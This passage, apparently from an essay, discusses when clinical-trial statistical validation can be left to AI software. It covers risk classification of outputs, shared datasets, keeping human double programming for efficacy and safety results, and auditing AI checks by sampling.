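This depends on identifying the low-risk outputs correctly. Yan and Zhang's software classified the cognitive scores as not needing extra human review, but that dataset had the worst match of the five. Alzheimer's trials commonly use such scores to judge whether a drug works, so a mistake there could change the main conclusion. Yan and Zhang accept that the software's thresholds need adjusting. A statistician should assign the risk level based on what depends on the output, because a simple-looking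 rule can still affect an important result.

Shared datasets also limit how much validation a team can leave to AI. A low-risk table may take its numbers from the participant dataset, which feeds almost every other result. A company could let AI validate the table but still have a person write the second version of that dataset.

For the main efficacy and safety results, having a person write the second version is the safer choice. An undetected error could do harm that far outweighs the few programmer-days saved by using AI, and no published test shows that an AI validator would catch as many errors as a person. AI could write a third version with little extra work, and this might expose mistakes that both people make because they share a habit.

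A company could use AI to check low-risk outputs and have people reprogram a random sample of them. If they reprogrammed 60 outputs and found no errors that the AI check had missed, the company could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its low-risk outputs contained such an error. The human programmers would need to work without seeing either earlier version, and the sample would still miss any mistake they shared with the AI.
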